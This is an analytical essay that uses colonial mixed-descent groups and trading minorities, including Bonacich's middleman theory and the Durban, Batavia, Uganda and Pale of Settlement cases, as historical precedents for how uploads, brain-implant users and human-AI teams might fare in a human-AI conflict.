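# Colonial intermediate groups and trading minorities as precedents for hybrid human-AI groups

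## The question and the groups compared

A hybrid group is any set of people or systems that combine human and AI elements. Three kinds would have no obvious side in a conflict between humans and AI systems: uploads, which are software emulations of human brains; augmented people, whose nervous systems work together with machine parts; and teams in which people and AI systems act as one unit. Parties to a conflict need a dividing line, a distinction by which they sort themselves and everyone else into sides. Between humans and AIs, the natural line runs between person and machine, and hybrids do not fall cleanly on either side of it.

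Nobody has observed such a conflict, but historians and sociologists have closely studied many groups that lived between two unequal and sometimes hostile parties. The European colonial empires produced two kinds in particular. People of mixed European and local descent often filled the lower and middle ranks of the colonial state, while immigrant traders bought, sold and lent among people whom the rulers seldom met. Some of these groups were protected for generations. Others lost their property to mobs or governments, or merged into the population around them. The historical question is which conditions led to these different outcomes. Whether the same conditions could hold for hybrids is a separate and more speculative question.

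### Three kinds of hybrid

An upload is a working model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to run the way that brain ran. A much less detailed imitation can look similar from outside. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which produces the same outputs by reproducing the causal process inside. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can copy the writer's style and opinions, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there is none. Only an emulation is an upload, so a chatbot that mimics a dead relative is not one.

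No human upload exists, and the science is a long way from one. Zanichelli and colleagues report that in 2025 researchers had complete connectomes (maps of which neurons connect to which) only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail was about one cubic millimetre of cortex, in which people had fully checked 104 neurons out of roughly 16,000 identified cells. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

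In March 2026 a startup called Eon Systems made a bolder claim, that it had joined a full fruit-fly brain emulation, of more than 125,000 neurons, to a virtual body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model rests on work that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, and Eon had not released the new part, the link to the body. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, describes how simple the 2024 model is. Every neuron gets the same settings, and the strength of every connection comes from the connectome multiplied by a single constant, which the researchers found by trial and error. A connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not their exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of the cells. Mineault was writing about a later wave of online stunts, in which people made virtual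 flies play video games, and he concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a writer who once found the whole idea absurd forecasts that the first human brain will run on a computer within the next few decades, but not within the next few years.

Augmented people already exist, in small numbers. A person is augmented when a device connected to the nervous system extends what he or she can do, while the biological brain stays in place. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, announced on 25 November 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved its first pivotal trial, a late-stage test that can support a request to sell a device. By then it had worked with more than 30 participants, according to the company's post in Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). The implant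 records neural activity through fine threads in the brain, and software turns the patient's intended movements into commands for a computer. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, cautions that the agency approved only the trial and that the implant remains experimental. The trial is for people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells behind voluntary movement. The device gives them another way to work a computer, a more limited change than most speculation about enhanced humans describes.

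In the loosest kind of human-AI team, common by 2026, a person at a keyboard hands tasks to an AI agent and checks the results. Much closer arrangements are possible. *Digital humans vs merge with AI?*, an online dialogue between mishka and Helm-Burger, discusses an AI system that supplies much of what a group of people see and hear and takes instructions from them at high speed, without surgery. A prototype from October 2026 falls between these two arrangements. A patient in a Neuralink trial who had lost his speech could think "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and an agent running on Grok, the model from Musk's AI company xAI, would carry it out on the computer by itself. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme* retells the company's own blog post and covers one man in his own home over three days, so it is evidence that somebody has built such a system,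 but of little else.

That patient is both an augmented person and half of a team, so the three kinds overlap. Membership can also change, because an upload could begin as a copy of a human being and choose to become something else. Helm-Burger defines a digital human narrowly, as a brain emulation that changes only in ways a biological brain could, which allows learning but not adding extra neurons. His partner in the dialogue answered that such a person would know how much they could gain by breaking the rule, perhaps many orders of magnitude, and that much would then depend on their keeping a promise.

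At least one proposal already groups human-AI teams with AI rather than with humans. Helm-Burger would confine such a team, including its human member, stop it from gathering power or resources of its own, and trust its scientific findings only after people without AI enhancement had verified them. These are the same sort of rules he wants for AI. He worries that good behaviour in people is fragile and that a human element in a system does not guarantee its safety.

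### Two rival answers

On one view, hybrids would erase the line between humans and AI. There would be a continuous range from people with no machine parts, through implant users, close-knit human-AI teams and uploads, to AI systems that owe nothing to any particular human brain. Anyone who wanted a war against "the machines" would have to decide where on that range the machines begin, and any choice would divide workplaces, families and even individual people. Sociologists use the term "boundary blurring" for changes that make it unclear which side someone belongs to, or that make the answer hardly matter. Some people favour merging humans with AI because they hope that two sides nobody can tell apart will not fight.

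On the other view, humans and AI systems would remain separate parties, one stronger than the other, with hybrids between them. Dealings between the two parties would be awkward enough to create work for anyone who understood both, and hybrids would do this work by interpreting, negotiating, passing on orders and perhaps enforcing them. The stronger party would be their patron, the one they depended on for protection or employment. The weaker party would deal with its rulers mostly through hybrids, and would direct at them much of the anger it felt towards the patron. A group in that position is a buffer. If relations broke down, the patron might abandon the hybrids or blame them for the trouble, leaving them with enemies on both sides. The structure is the same whether humans or AIs are the stronger party.

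The two views do not exhaust the possibilities, since hybrids might also join one side outright or split between the two.

### Two families of precedent

In colonies, a few officials governed a great many people. Around 1900 the Indian Civil Service, the elite corps at the head of British administration in India, had roughly a thousand officers, nearly all of them British, for a population approaching 300 million. They could not deal with so many subjects one by one. Many spoke the local languages badly and moved to another district before they had learned much about the one they were in. So colonial governments relied on go-betweens. Some were local, such as chiefs, clerks, interpreters and policemen. Others came from abroad, and governments sometimes recruited them in one colony for work in another. These go-betweens bridged what is called the status gap, a social distance between elite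 and masses so wide that direct dealings become rare or difficult.

An intermediate group is any group that ranks between a dominant and a subordinate population, regardless of how it got there. Two kinds of such groups matter for the comparison.

Mixed-descent groups, such as the Anglo-Indians, have ancestors on both sides. The Anglo-Indians descend from European men, mostly British, and Indian women. Under British rule, a large share of them worked on the railways and in the telegraph and customs services.

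Middleman minorities are ethnic minorities that concentrate in trade, lending and brokerage between other groups. According to the encyclopedia entry *Middleman Minorities*, the sociologist Hubert Blalock coined the term in 1967, and Edna Bonacich's 1973 article *A Theory of Middleman Minorities* remains the central work. Indians in East Africa are a standard case. Under British rule they ran many of the shops in Kenya and Uganda, bought crops from African farmers and sold them imported goods on credit. They were better off than most of their customers but had far less political power than the British.

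Bonacich objected to treating mixed-descent groups and middleman minorities as one phenomenon, although both stood in the middle and could serve as buffers. One reason to separate them is that ancestry defines a mixed-descent group, while occupation and foreignness define a middleman minority. An Anglo-Indian engine driver did not act as a broker, but he ranked above Indian labourers and below British managers because the railways largely kept such posts for men of European or part-European descent. An Indian shopkeeper in Kampala usually had no British or African forebears, and he stood between the British and the Ugandans because of his work.

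This difference also affects the risks each man faces. A shopkeeper's customers may resent his prices and the debts they owe him, and a government can call him a foreigner and expel him. These risks apply less to the engine driver, who collects no debts and whose grandmother was born nearby, so there is no obvious country to expel him to. He is at risk because his job, schooling and right to live in a certain street may all depend on the rule that classifies him, which a new government can rewrite.

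Hybrids divide along similar lines. An upload resembles a person of mixed descent because it has a human origin and a machine body, and it cannot give up either. A human-AI team is more like the trader, because its position comes from work that its members could in principle stop doing. Augmented people could fit either category, depending on whether others came to see the implant as a tool or as part of what the person is, like descent.

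In this report, "caste" means any ranked social or legal category, Hindu or not. Older writers on mixed-descent groups use the word in this loose way. "Coloured" is an offensive word for a person in Britain and the United States, but in South Africa it is the official name of a population group mostly descended from the Cape's indigenous peoples, people whom the Dutch enslaved and brought there, and Europeans. Many members of the group use the name for themselves, though some reject it.

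### What a precedent can show

A historical case can reveal a mechanism and the conditions it needed, so that we can ask whether those conditions hold elsewhere. The status gap is one example. If Indian traders found a living in Uganda because British officials and African farmers could hardly deal with each other directly, then anyone who expects hybrids to become brokers has to show what would keep humans and AI systems from dealing directly. That will be hard to show, because AI systems already converse with millions of people in their own languages. Another example is host hostility, the opposition that a middleman minority meets from the society it lives in. One explanation traces it partly to the fact that many traders were sojourners, migrants who intended to go home and so never fully settled. An upload has no home country, so anyone who applies this explanation to uploads must say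 what would take the place of one.

A single case can also refute a general claim. South Africa had a large population of mixed descent and, after 1948, one of the strictest racial codes of the twentieth century. Mixture alone is therefore not enough to remove a division between groups, and anyone who thinks hybrids would remove one needs to identify a further condition.

No collection of such cases can establish the probability that a middleman minority will suffer mass violence. Dividing the number of groups that have suffered it by the total would be unreliable, because both numbers are uncertain. Scholars usually include the Jews of Europe, the Chinese of Southeast Asia, the Armenians of the Ottoman Empire, the Parsis of India and the Japanese of the United States, among others. The Ottoman government destroyed most of its Armenian population during the First World War, while the Parsis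 have lived in India for many centuries, mostly in peace. Even a single group can be classified differently at different dates. The American government interned most of the Japanese Americans on the US mainland in 1942, though few of those in Hawaii, and within a few decades their descendants were on average more prosperous than other Americans. The total is uncertain because historians are drawn to groups that met with catastrophe, and a minority that quietly married into its neighbours may never have been counted. Several of the cases are also not independent, because they occurred inside one empire, under officials who copied one another's methods.

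The colonial cases also differ from the new one in that every party was human. People on either side could marry, learn each other's languages and raise children together, and an intermediate group grew no faster than births and migration allowed. Anglo-Indians were a small fraction of India's population and could not change that. An upload, as Helm-Burger points out, could copy itself cheaply and quickly, keep backups, and run much faster than a biological brain. A lesson that depends on the intermediate group staying small may not apply to a group that can double in size in an afternoon.

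## Why some minorities end up in the middle

Georg Simmel, writing in Germany in the early twentieth century, observed that throughout economic history traders were usually strangers and strangers were usually traders. When newcomers reach a settled place, other people already own the land and work in the workshops, but trade can nearly always absorb a few more. Max Weber put more weight on religion. He claimed that Jews' ethics let them do things in business with strangers that were forbidden among themselves, and that this suited moneylending better than modern industry. *Some Problems in the Sociology of the Ethnic Economy* traces these ideas through American sociology to a revival in the 1950s, and finds contradictions and dubious assumptions in the literature that revival produced.

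### The status gap

Irwin Rinder (1958–59) and Hubert Blalock (1967) looked for the cause in the society that received the migrants. Where nobles or colonial officials stand far above everyone else, somebody still has to sell cloth to the peasants, buy their crops and collect their rents. *A Theory of Middleman Minorities* (Bonacich 1973) sets out reasons why this work would fall to foreigners. A nobleman who haggles with peasants loses standing among other nobles, whereas a foreign trader has no place in that ranking and can deal with anybody. The trader also has no relatives among his customers, so he can insist on payment where a local shopkeeper would have to make allowances for his cousins. Because he names the price and asks for the rent, the peasants get angry at him rather than at the landowner, who stays out of sight.

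An elite needs that buffer most when the masses are close to revolt, but that is also when it has most reason to let the minority suffer. If it sends soldiers to defend foreign shopkeepers from a crowd, the crowd may turn against the elite. If it stands aside, it loses some convenience and may even escape its debts. So if the status-gap account is right, a middleman minority should be fairly safe in quiet times and in great danger when the elite and the masses clash.

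Bonacich accepted that a gap might help such groups get started, but objected that they outlast it. Chinese traders stayed on in Southeast Asia after the colonial rulers left, and so did Indians in East Africa. Similar groups, such as Indians in Britain and Japanese in the United States, appeared in industrial countries that had no peasantry or colonial caste. The same peoples also took up the same occupations wherever they went, which is hard to explain by conditions in any one receiving country.

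This objection is weaker for the post-colonial cases, because the distance between a Kenyan or Ugandan minister and a farmer could still be very large after independence. The industrial cases are harder to answer. Zenner, in *American Jewry in the Light of Middleman Minority Theories*, agrees that the United States had no wide gap for Jewish immigrants to fill, only niches that opened and closed. Jewish peddlers competed with Yankee ones, and Jewish shopkeepers moved into slums where other traders saw neither honour nor profit. Koreans and Chaldeans, a Christian people from Iraq, later took over many of those shops. Some niches, such as pawnbroking and selling liquor, were open because the work was disreputable. Zenner describes such businesses as a kind of "moral brokerage", since they supply things that people want but would rather not be responsible for. They fill a gap of a sort, though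 it has little to do with the gap between lords and peasants.

Bonacich pointed out that discrimination usually damages a group's solidarity and pride and drives it to the bottom of society. She therefore did not accept, as a general rule, the older explanation that minorities pushed out of good jobs by hostile majorities closed ranks and prospered in whatever trades remained.

### A model that starts with the migrant

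Every middleman group Bonacich examined had started out as sojourners, migrants who planned to return home. She drew eleven causal links from that plan to the group becoming a permanent minority.

A migrant who expects to return home in a few years has a reason to accept hardship now. He works long hours, spends little, sends money back and avoids any business he could not sell quickly. A broker may never own the goods he deals in, and a moneylender's capital is already money, but an orchard or a factory ties its owner down for decades. Bonacich noticed that the same reasoning applies to barbers, goldsmiths, doctors and growers of fast-ripening vegetables, who are not intermediaries. All these occupations are liquid, meaning that their owners can turn them into cash or take them along. She concluded that "middleman minority" was a misnomer, though she kept the term for convenience.

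Sojourning also affects whom people trust. A migrant who plans to go home will meet people from his own district again but may never again see his current neighbours. So he lends to people from his district, marries among them and sends his children to their schools. He stays out of local politics unless it affects his own group. In Bonacich's account, quarrels over dialect, region and sect often divided these communities, and faded mainly when members dealt with outsiders.

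This solidarity cuts costs. Members can borrow cheaply from one another or join a rotating credit association, in which everyone pays into a pot and members take turns receiving all of it. Shopkeepers hire relatives, who accept long hours and low pay because they expect to become partners or get help with a shop of their own. In San Francisco in 1909, laundry employees worked 49 hours a week in white-owned firms, 50 to 63 in French-owned firms and 60 to 72 in Japanese-owned firms. The Japanese firms also paid less than the white ones, whose owners had to deal with a union. Some groups organised a whole line of business. Before the Second World War, Japanese growers in southern California sold to Japanese wholesalers, who sold to Japanese greengrocers. A Japanese American shoemakers' guild set prices and controlled where its members could open shops.

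The same habits may help explain how such groups escaped debt. Japanese farmers in California began on credit from non-Japanese landowners and suppliers. Similar loans reduced black cotton farmers in the American South, and peasants in Burma, to something close to serfdom, yet the Japanese were soon buying land. Bonacich credits thrift and mutual help, but her comparison leaves out the sheriffs and courts that sided with creditors against black farmers in the South.

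Low costs and a preference for liquid trades can together concentrate most of a group in a few occupations that it dominates. Bonacich treats this combination as the distinguishing feature of middleman minorities. Her clearest example is Cambodia in 1962–63, where the Chinese were 7.4 percent of the population and 95 percent of the commercial class. That class included 84 percent of the country's Chinese. Almost no Chinese farmed or fished, although 86 percent of Cambodia's people did. The pattern was less uniform elsewhere. In Stamford, Connecticut, Jews were about 5 percent of the population in 1938 and owned 15 of the town's 16 men's clothing stores but only 23 of its 188 groceries.

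Bonacich considered sojourning necessary but not sufficient for a group to become middlemen, since many migrant labourers save hard and go home without ever opening a shop. Nearly all the groups that did become middlemen came from Asia and the Near East, so she accepted that the culture of the home country must contribute something. But culture could not be sufficient either, because most of these traders had been poor at home and had not been in business. Indians also kept shops in Africa while outsiders, the Parsis and Armenians, traded in India.

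The claim that sojourning is necessary has not held up well. Bonacich herself had difficulty fitting Jews, Armenians and Parsis into it. She argued that they were at a later stage of the same cycle and still felt attached to an ancestral homeland, but the Parsis' ancestors left Persia more than a thousand years ago, and a condition broad enough to include them is difficult to test. Zenner adds that Jewish immigrants came to North America to settle, and went back less often than the Italians, who did not become a middleman minority. Bonacich never said that all sojourners become traders, so the Italian case is consistent with her theory, but the Jewish case counts against it because most members of that trading minority had come to stay.

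### Quarrels with customers, rivals and workers

Bonacich attributed host hostility to three conflicts of interest. She thought most sociologists were wrong to look for its causes in the psychology or traditions of the people who felt it.

Middleman minorities make their living as sellers and landlords, so their interests conflict with those of their customers and tenants over prices and rents. In 1949, Africans in Durban attacked Indians and their shops and homes. Many Africans lived at the edge of the city in shacks without sanitation, on small plots for which their Indian landlords often charged exorbitant rents. They bought their maize meal, sugar and condensed milk from Indian shops, where prices had been rising since the Second World War.

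Other businesses complain instead that they cannot match the minority's prices. In a report on Japanese farming prepared in 1919, California officials protested that whole families, including small children, worked in the fields from dawn to dark, even on Sundays, and that no American farmer could compete without living the same way. The officials wanted a stronger law to force the Japanese off the land. Competitors can also come from groups with lower social standing than the minority. By 1911, Chinese immigrants who had arrived in Jamaica as labourers had opened groceries across the island, and Jamaicans who might have kept those shops themselves had noticed. After independence, would-be shopkeepers in former colonies often had the support of their government, which could deny the minority business licences or impose special taxes on it.

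Workers object to the minority's cheap and loyal labour. A grocery clerk who asks for higher wages may put his employer out of business if the shop across the road gives its clerks board, lodging and career prospects in place of higher wages. In 1937 a Los Angeles union, Local 770 of the Retail Food Clerks, tried to solve this problem by recruiting the Japanese clerks too, but they refused. Clerks in such shops usually felt closer to their employers than to the union, and expected to own shops one day. The union then picketed the Japanese stores.

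Customers, competitors and workers want different things, but they can agree that the minority is clannish. They accuse it of being loyal to another country and sending its profits there. Bonacich contrasts such minorities with the Amish, who keep to themselves just as much but are largely self-sufficient and arouse no such alarm. She argues that people are frightened by the combination of separateness and economic power.

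Hostility then reinforces the conditions that caused it. A group that meets insults and restrictions draws closer together, and its members become confined to neighbourhoods they once chose. Laws against owning land push more of them into trade. The homeland matters more as a place to flee to, but many cannot go back, either because a foreign power has conquered their country or because they have done too well abroad. Some Japanese who did return found life harder in Japan and crossed the Pacific again. Migrants who stay and give up the idea of going home marry outside the group, hire outsiders and gradually stop being a middleman minority. Those who still think of returning become what Simmel called strangers, people who come today and stay tomorrow but never fully settle.

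### The dispute over scapegoating

This account led Bonacich to reject the popular view that rulers pick an innocent minority as a scapegoat. Observers get that impression, she thought, because old enemies suddenly unite against the same people, but they do so for different reasons. In South Africa, white shopkeepers wanted to be rid of Indian competitors, African tenants resented their Indian landlords, and African traders hoped to get the Indians' business. She saw this as a temporary coalition that needed no invented grievance to bring it together.

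She expected defenders of the status-gap account to reply that the Durban rioters had attacked Indians in place of the whites who were really responsible for their condition. She answered that people in Thailand said much the same things about Chinese traders, although no white group ruled the country. Thailand is not a strong counterexample, because an elite does not have to be foreign to benefit from a buffer. The country had a Thai monarchy, a Thai aristocracy and a powerful Thai bureaucracy, and a wide social distance separated them from the rice farmers who sold to the Chinese. And in Durban, white governments had made the laws that restricted where Africans could live, which must have improved the bargaining position of anyone with a plot to let.

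A more recent model suggests that real grievances and deliberate scapegoating can go together. Bramoullé and Morault (2021), in *Violence against Rich Ethnic Minorities*, describe a country with three groups: a small ruling elite that lives on rents such as oil money or foreign aid, a small rich minority that runs the taxable economy, and a poor majority. The rulers choose a tax rate for the minority and a handout for the poor. The poor then remain peaceful, attack the rulers or attack the minority, whichever pays best. Violence destroys a share of the wealth, and the attackers keep what is left. If they overthrow the rulers, they capture the rents and the tax revenue but lose the handout. If they attack the minority, they get the handout as well as everything the minority has left after tax. The minority is therefore the better target when

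T + (1 − τ)Y > R + (τ − c)Y

where T is the total handout, Y the minority's income, τ the tax rate, c the cost of taxation as a share of that income, and R the rents.

Suppose the rents are 60, the minority earns 100 and there is no handout. At a tax rate of 50 percent, with 15 lost to the cost of taxation, the minority keeps 50 and the rulers have 95, so a mob would rob the rulers. The rulers can make themselves safer, though poorer, by cutting the rate to 20 percent. If the cost of taxation then falls to 2, the minority keeps 80 and the rulers have 78, so the mob would rob the minority instead.

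Bramoullé and Morault find that rulers do this only as a last resort, when the poor can easily resort to violence. When the threat is milder, the rulers tax the minority heavily and use part of the money to buy peace. If the minority starts out much richer than the rulers, the rulers need not do anything, because the minority is already the obvious target. In this model, the poor have a material reason to attack, as Bonacich insisted, but the rulers help decide whom they attack.

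The model assumes that the minority and its wealth stay in place. But Bonacich's traders preferred liquid wealth partly so that they could take it with them if they left, and a mob gains little by attacking people who have already moved their wealth abroad.

The best-known recent argument of this kind comes from the legal scholar Amy Chua, who holds that globalisation has widened the inequality between economically dominant minorities and the majority, and so fuelled violence against those minorities. Bramoullé and Morault cite her estimates that the Chinese were about 1 percent of the population of the Philippines and controlled 60 percent of the private economy, and that in Indonesia they were 3 percent of the population and controlled 70 percent. Statistical tests of her thesis have had mixed results.

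Any theory that traces attacks on a minority to real conflicts of interest can be accused of blaming the victims. Bonacich explains why people burned Indian shops partly by how Indian families saved, hired and married. She anticipated this objection and said she was trying to explain such acts, not justify them. That distinction is fair. Her model also gives no grounds for blaming only one side, because the hosts' hostility helps create the clannishness they complain about.

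Her evidence is more of a problem. She calls each side's point of view "reasonable", but some of her sources for the hosts' view, such as the California officials, were campaigning against the minority. She also extends her argument to the most extreme measures, saying that middleman groups are so well organised that mild measures fail and governments turn to harsher ones. When Southeast Asian governments reserved import permits for inexperienced local businessmen, many of the new holders sold the permits to the Chinese. Her argument may explain why a government moves from licences to expulsion, but it explains genocide poorly. The Nazi government had driven Jews out of German business almost completely by the end of 1938, and the systematic killing began in 1941, when they had no economic power left.

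### Eurasians and mestizos

Blalock applied the idea more widely than most writers, counting the Eurasians of Indonesia and the mestizos of Brazil among the middlemen. Bonacich disagreed in a footnote, arguing that people of mixed descent lose the advantages of foreignness and that there was little evidence that Eurasians, for example, had concentrated in trade or similar occupations.

Given Bonacich's point about foreignness, much of the status-gap account does not apply to people of mixed descent. A Eurasian shopkeeper might have had cousins among his customers, and he could hardly ignore the local ranking of Europeans over Indonesians when his own position depended on it. He was also not a sojourner in Bonacich's sense, since he was born in the country where he worked. The rest of her model, which uses sojourning to explain thrift, liquid trades and lasting attachment to a homeland, therefore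 does not fit him either. Many people of mixed descent, such as the Anglo-Indians, instead held government or railway posts. A government post is highly illiquid, because its holder cannot sell it or take it abroad.

Anyone who deals with the public on the elite's behalf can serve as a buffer, even if they are not an outsider. A policeman or ticket inspector can attract anger meant for the government whether or not he has foreign ancestry. An upload, with a human past and perhaps living relatives, could not easily pass for a neutral outsider, but it could still draw anger in the same way.

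### Later revisions

In 1980 Bonacich and the sociologist Jonathan Turner published a broader version of the theory, which Sik (2012) reprints in Hungarian in the migration textbook *A migráció szociológiája*. They brought the status gap back as one of several conditions that help a middleman minority form. In their view, besides a gap in wealth and power, it must be hard to rise from one class to another, each class must be close-knit enough to keep newcomers out, and there must be demand for goods that the natives do not supply or cannot supply cheaply. The migrants should be few but not too few, culturally distinct, and still in touch with home. Typically they are farmers whose land no longer supports them but who have some experience of markets.

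Turner and Bonacich argue that once a middleman group exists, it no longer depends much on the conditions that produced it. Hostility, concentration in a few trades and internal organisation keep one another going. This cycle can explain why middlemen outlast the status gap that may have produced them. But Turner and Bonacich say they gathered no evidence for or against any of this, so their account is a well-ordered list of hypotheses.

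Scholars disagree about how much culture explains. The economist Thomas Sowell, in a 1996 book, stressed the skills and habits that groups such as the Chinese and the Jews brought with them. The encyclopedia entry *Middleman Minorities* gives at least equal weight to blocked opportunity. Chinese immigrants to the United States in the nineteenth century faced violence in the goldfields and could not become citizens, and they clustered together to survive. This resembles the discrimination theory that Bonacich rejected, but the two views can be reconciled if the effect depends on the kind of discrimination. Rules that bar a group from wage work and landowning push it towards the middle if its members can still open shops, and to the bottom if they cannot.

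Mandorff (2005), in *Social Discrimination and Occupational Specialization*, argues that social exclusion can lead a minority to specialise in certain occupations, even without special skills to begin with or barriers to other jobs. If people learn a trade partly from those they spend their free time with, a small group that others shun socially will pass on its trade secrets very efficiently and can become better than the majority at certain occupations. Mandorff applies the idea to American census data and uses it to explain why ethnic groups specialise more in self-employment than in waged work.

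*The Ethnic Ownership Economy* (2003) describes how middleman theory grew from the study of classic trading minorities into the study of immigrant and minority business in general, most of which operates without an elite's backing. *Middleman Minorities* distinguishes middlemen from other minority shopkeepers by their customers. Korean shopkeepers in Los Angeles who sold mainly to African Americans, and lived outside their customers' neighbourhoods, count as middlemen. Cuban shopkeepers in Miami who sold to their Cuban neighbours do not, and nobody could use them as a buffer between groups.

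The theory's central cycle is also less certain than Bonacich suggested. She held that hostility binds a minority together. Zenner, who combined several of these theories into a single diagram, records their critics' objection that hostility can also make people assimilate faster to escape it, until little of the group is left. Both have happened, sometimes to members of the same family. A theory that allows for both outcomes needs to specify when to expect each, but Bonacich left that question for another paper. She suggested in a footnote that changing economic conditions were one important factor. When chain stores and supermarkets made the family shop less profitable, the children went to work for other people.

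## When trading minorities are attacked, and when they are left alone

Writers on middleman minorities often warn that people in the middle become targets for both sides. Customers may burn the traders' shops, rulers may turn on traders they once invited, or a new government may expel them after the old rulers leave. A defence against one attacker may be useless against another. Traders who fear a mob usually want soldiers nearby, but in Batavia in 1740 soldiers did much of the killing.

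### Durban, 1949

On 13 January 1949, an Indian shop worker in central Durban struck a 14-year-old African boy, whose head went through a window. Africans queuing for buses nearby saw him bleeding, and crowds began to stone Indian people, buses and shops. The next day the violence spread to Cato Manor, where many Africans had Indian landlords. Rioters burned houses there and killed or raped some of their occupants. Police, soldiers and sailors ended the riot by firing on the crowds. The official count was 142 deaths: 87 Africans, 50 Indians, one white person and four unidentified people. Police and troops had shot most of the Africans who died.

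The rioters were below the minority in the social hierarchy, and they had the complaints about rents and prices that Bonacich includes in her model. Witnesses also saw white bystanders cheering them on, and critics accused the police of doing little on the first evening. But the government used lethal force to stop the riot, so it did not leave the minority entirely unprotected.

The South African government then went after the same minority by law. The National Party, which had come to power in 1948, regarded Indians as foreigners who ought to go to India, although most were born in South Africa. Its Group Areas Act of 1950 gave each race its own districts, and officials in Durban used it to move tens of thousands of Indians out of their homes, including those in Cato Manor. Durban's Indians were therefore attacked by both rioters and the government within a few years, but the two wanted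 different things. After apartheid, a 1994 law let families claim land they had lost under racial legislation, which included land lost in the removals but not property the rioters had destroyed.

The riot did not permanently divide Africans and Indians. Leaders of the two communities issued a joint appeal for calm within weeks, and in 1952 their organisations jointly ran the Defiance Campaign, in which thousands of volunteers deliberately broke apartheid laws.

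### Batavia, 1740

The Dutch East India Company founded Batavia, now Jakarta, in 1619, and encouraged Chinese people to settle there because it needed traders and craftsmen. By the 1730s they ran much of the city's retail trade and most of the sugar mills around it. Then the sugar trade declined, mills closed, and unemployed Chinese labourers roamed the countryside. In 1740 the Company started rounding up Chinese people it thought suspicious, intending to ship them to Ceylon. A rumour spread that the crews threw them overboard once out of sight of land.

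In early October, bands of labourers attacked Company posts, killed several dozen soldiers and advanced on the city. Most of the Chinese inside the walls had taken no part. On 9 October a search of their houses for weapons turned into a massacre that lasted for days. Soldiers, sailors and townspeople joined in, as did some of the Indonesians whom the Dutch held as slaves. The governor-general, Adriaan Valckenier, had Chinese prisoners killed as well. Historians usually put the death toll at about 10,000.

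In Batavia, the Company led the attack on the middlemen it had patronised, and some of its other subjects helped. Under the status-gap account, an elite would sacrifice its buffer to an angry population, but the Company killed its middlemen because it suspected them of siding with a revolt by poor labourers who shared their origins. A shopkeeper inside the walls could do very little about that suspicion. The Qing court in China regarded emigrants as people who had abandoned their country, and it took no action against the Dutch.

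Some of the labourers who escaped joined Javanese forces and fought the Company until 1743. The Company arrested Valckenier, who died in prison in 1751 before his case was decided. It also let Chinese traders back, to a quarter outside the walls, because the city could not manage without them, though that dependence had not protected the Chinese residents in 1740.

### Uganda, 1972

Uganda's Asians, as the British called people of Indian and Pakistani origin, made up about one percent of the population but owned a large share of the country's trade and industry. In 1959 and 1960, while Uganda was still under British rule, African nationalists in Buganda, the kingdom around Kampala, organised a boycott of Asian shops. After independence in 1962, Asians could apply for Ugandan citizenship, but many kept their British passports as insurance.

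In 1968 Britain made that insurance much less valuable. Kenya had begun to restrict the work that non-citizens could do, and Kenyan Asians with British passports were arriving in London in large numbers. Parliament passed the Commonwealth Immigrants Act in three days. British passport holders from overseas could now enter freely only if they, a parent or a grandparent had been born in Britain or acquired citizenship there. White settlers could usually meet this test, but most Asians could not and had to wait for one of a small number of entry vouchers. In 1973 the European Commission of Human Rights concluded that Britain had discriminated by race, and that this amounted to degrading treatment in 25 of the cases before it.

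Idi Amin, an army officer who had seized power in Uganda in 1971, announced the expulsion of the country's Asians on 4 August 1972 and gave them 90 days to leave. The order targeted non-citizens, but officials also rejected many people's claims to Ugandan citizenship over details of their paperwork. More than 50,000 people left, and they could take hardly any money. Britain accepted that it had to admit its nationals if another country expelled them, and took in about 28,000. Canada and India each took several thousand.

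Amin's new government attacked Uganda's Asians, and many Ugandans approved. Britain had spent four years making it harder for them to leave on their own terms. If a family had been able to move to Leicester in 1969, it might have sold its shop first. Amin's government gave the shops, farms and factories largely to soldiers, officials and their friends. Few of them had run a business, and many shelves were soon empty.

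Restitution took two decades. Amin fell in 1979, and a 1982 law allowed former owners to claim their property. The process moved slowly until the 1990s, when President Yoweri Museveni's government, which wanted foreign investment, returned thousands of buildings and businesses. The Madhvani family recovered its sugar estate and expanded it. Many other owners, by then settled in Britain or Canada, sold what they got back.

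### Pogroms in the Pale of Settlement

Finding out what set the years of the three disasters apart requires records of the quiet years too. *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence* (Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya, 2020) covers both for the Pale of Settlement, the western part of the Russian Empire where the state required nearly all its Jews to live. The law kept Jews out of farming in most of the Pale. In 1897 they were 11 percent of its population, 37 percent of its moneylenders and 92 percent of its grain traders. Most Jews there were poor, and they had no special relationship with the crown.

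Grosfeld and colleagues divided the Pale into 576 grid cells, each spanning half a degree of latitude and longitude, and followed them from 1800 to 1927. They counted 638 pogroms, meaning mob attacks on Jews as a group. On average, a cell had about a 0.5 percent chance of a pogrom in any year. Nearly all the pogroms came in three waves, in 1881–82, 1903–06 and 1917–21.

They then tested three possible causes of the bad years. The first was local crop failure, which left peasants unable to repay their loans. They inferred most of these failures from reconstructed spring temperatures, because very hot springs ruined the grain. The second was a sharp rise in grain prices across the Pale, caused by bad harvests in the main grain regions. The third was political turmoil, which included lost wars, invasions, revolutions, general strikes and violent changes of ruler.

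Their regressions used fixed effects for each cell and each year. The cell effects remove lasting differences between places, such as an unusually hostile population, and the year effects remove changes that affected every place at once. The regressions therefore test whether pogroms became more likely in a particular place when its circumstances changed.

Economic trouble alone did not make pogroms more likely. The famine of 1891, the Russian Empire's worst, came in a politically calm period and brought no wave of pogroms. But during political turmoil, a local crop failure raised the chance of a pogrom by 2.9 percentage points, and high grain prices raised it by 3.8. VoxEU's *Political and economic drivers of pogroms* points out that turmoil without hunger was not enough either, since neither Napoleon's invasion nor the Crimean War brought a wave.

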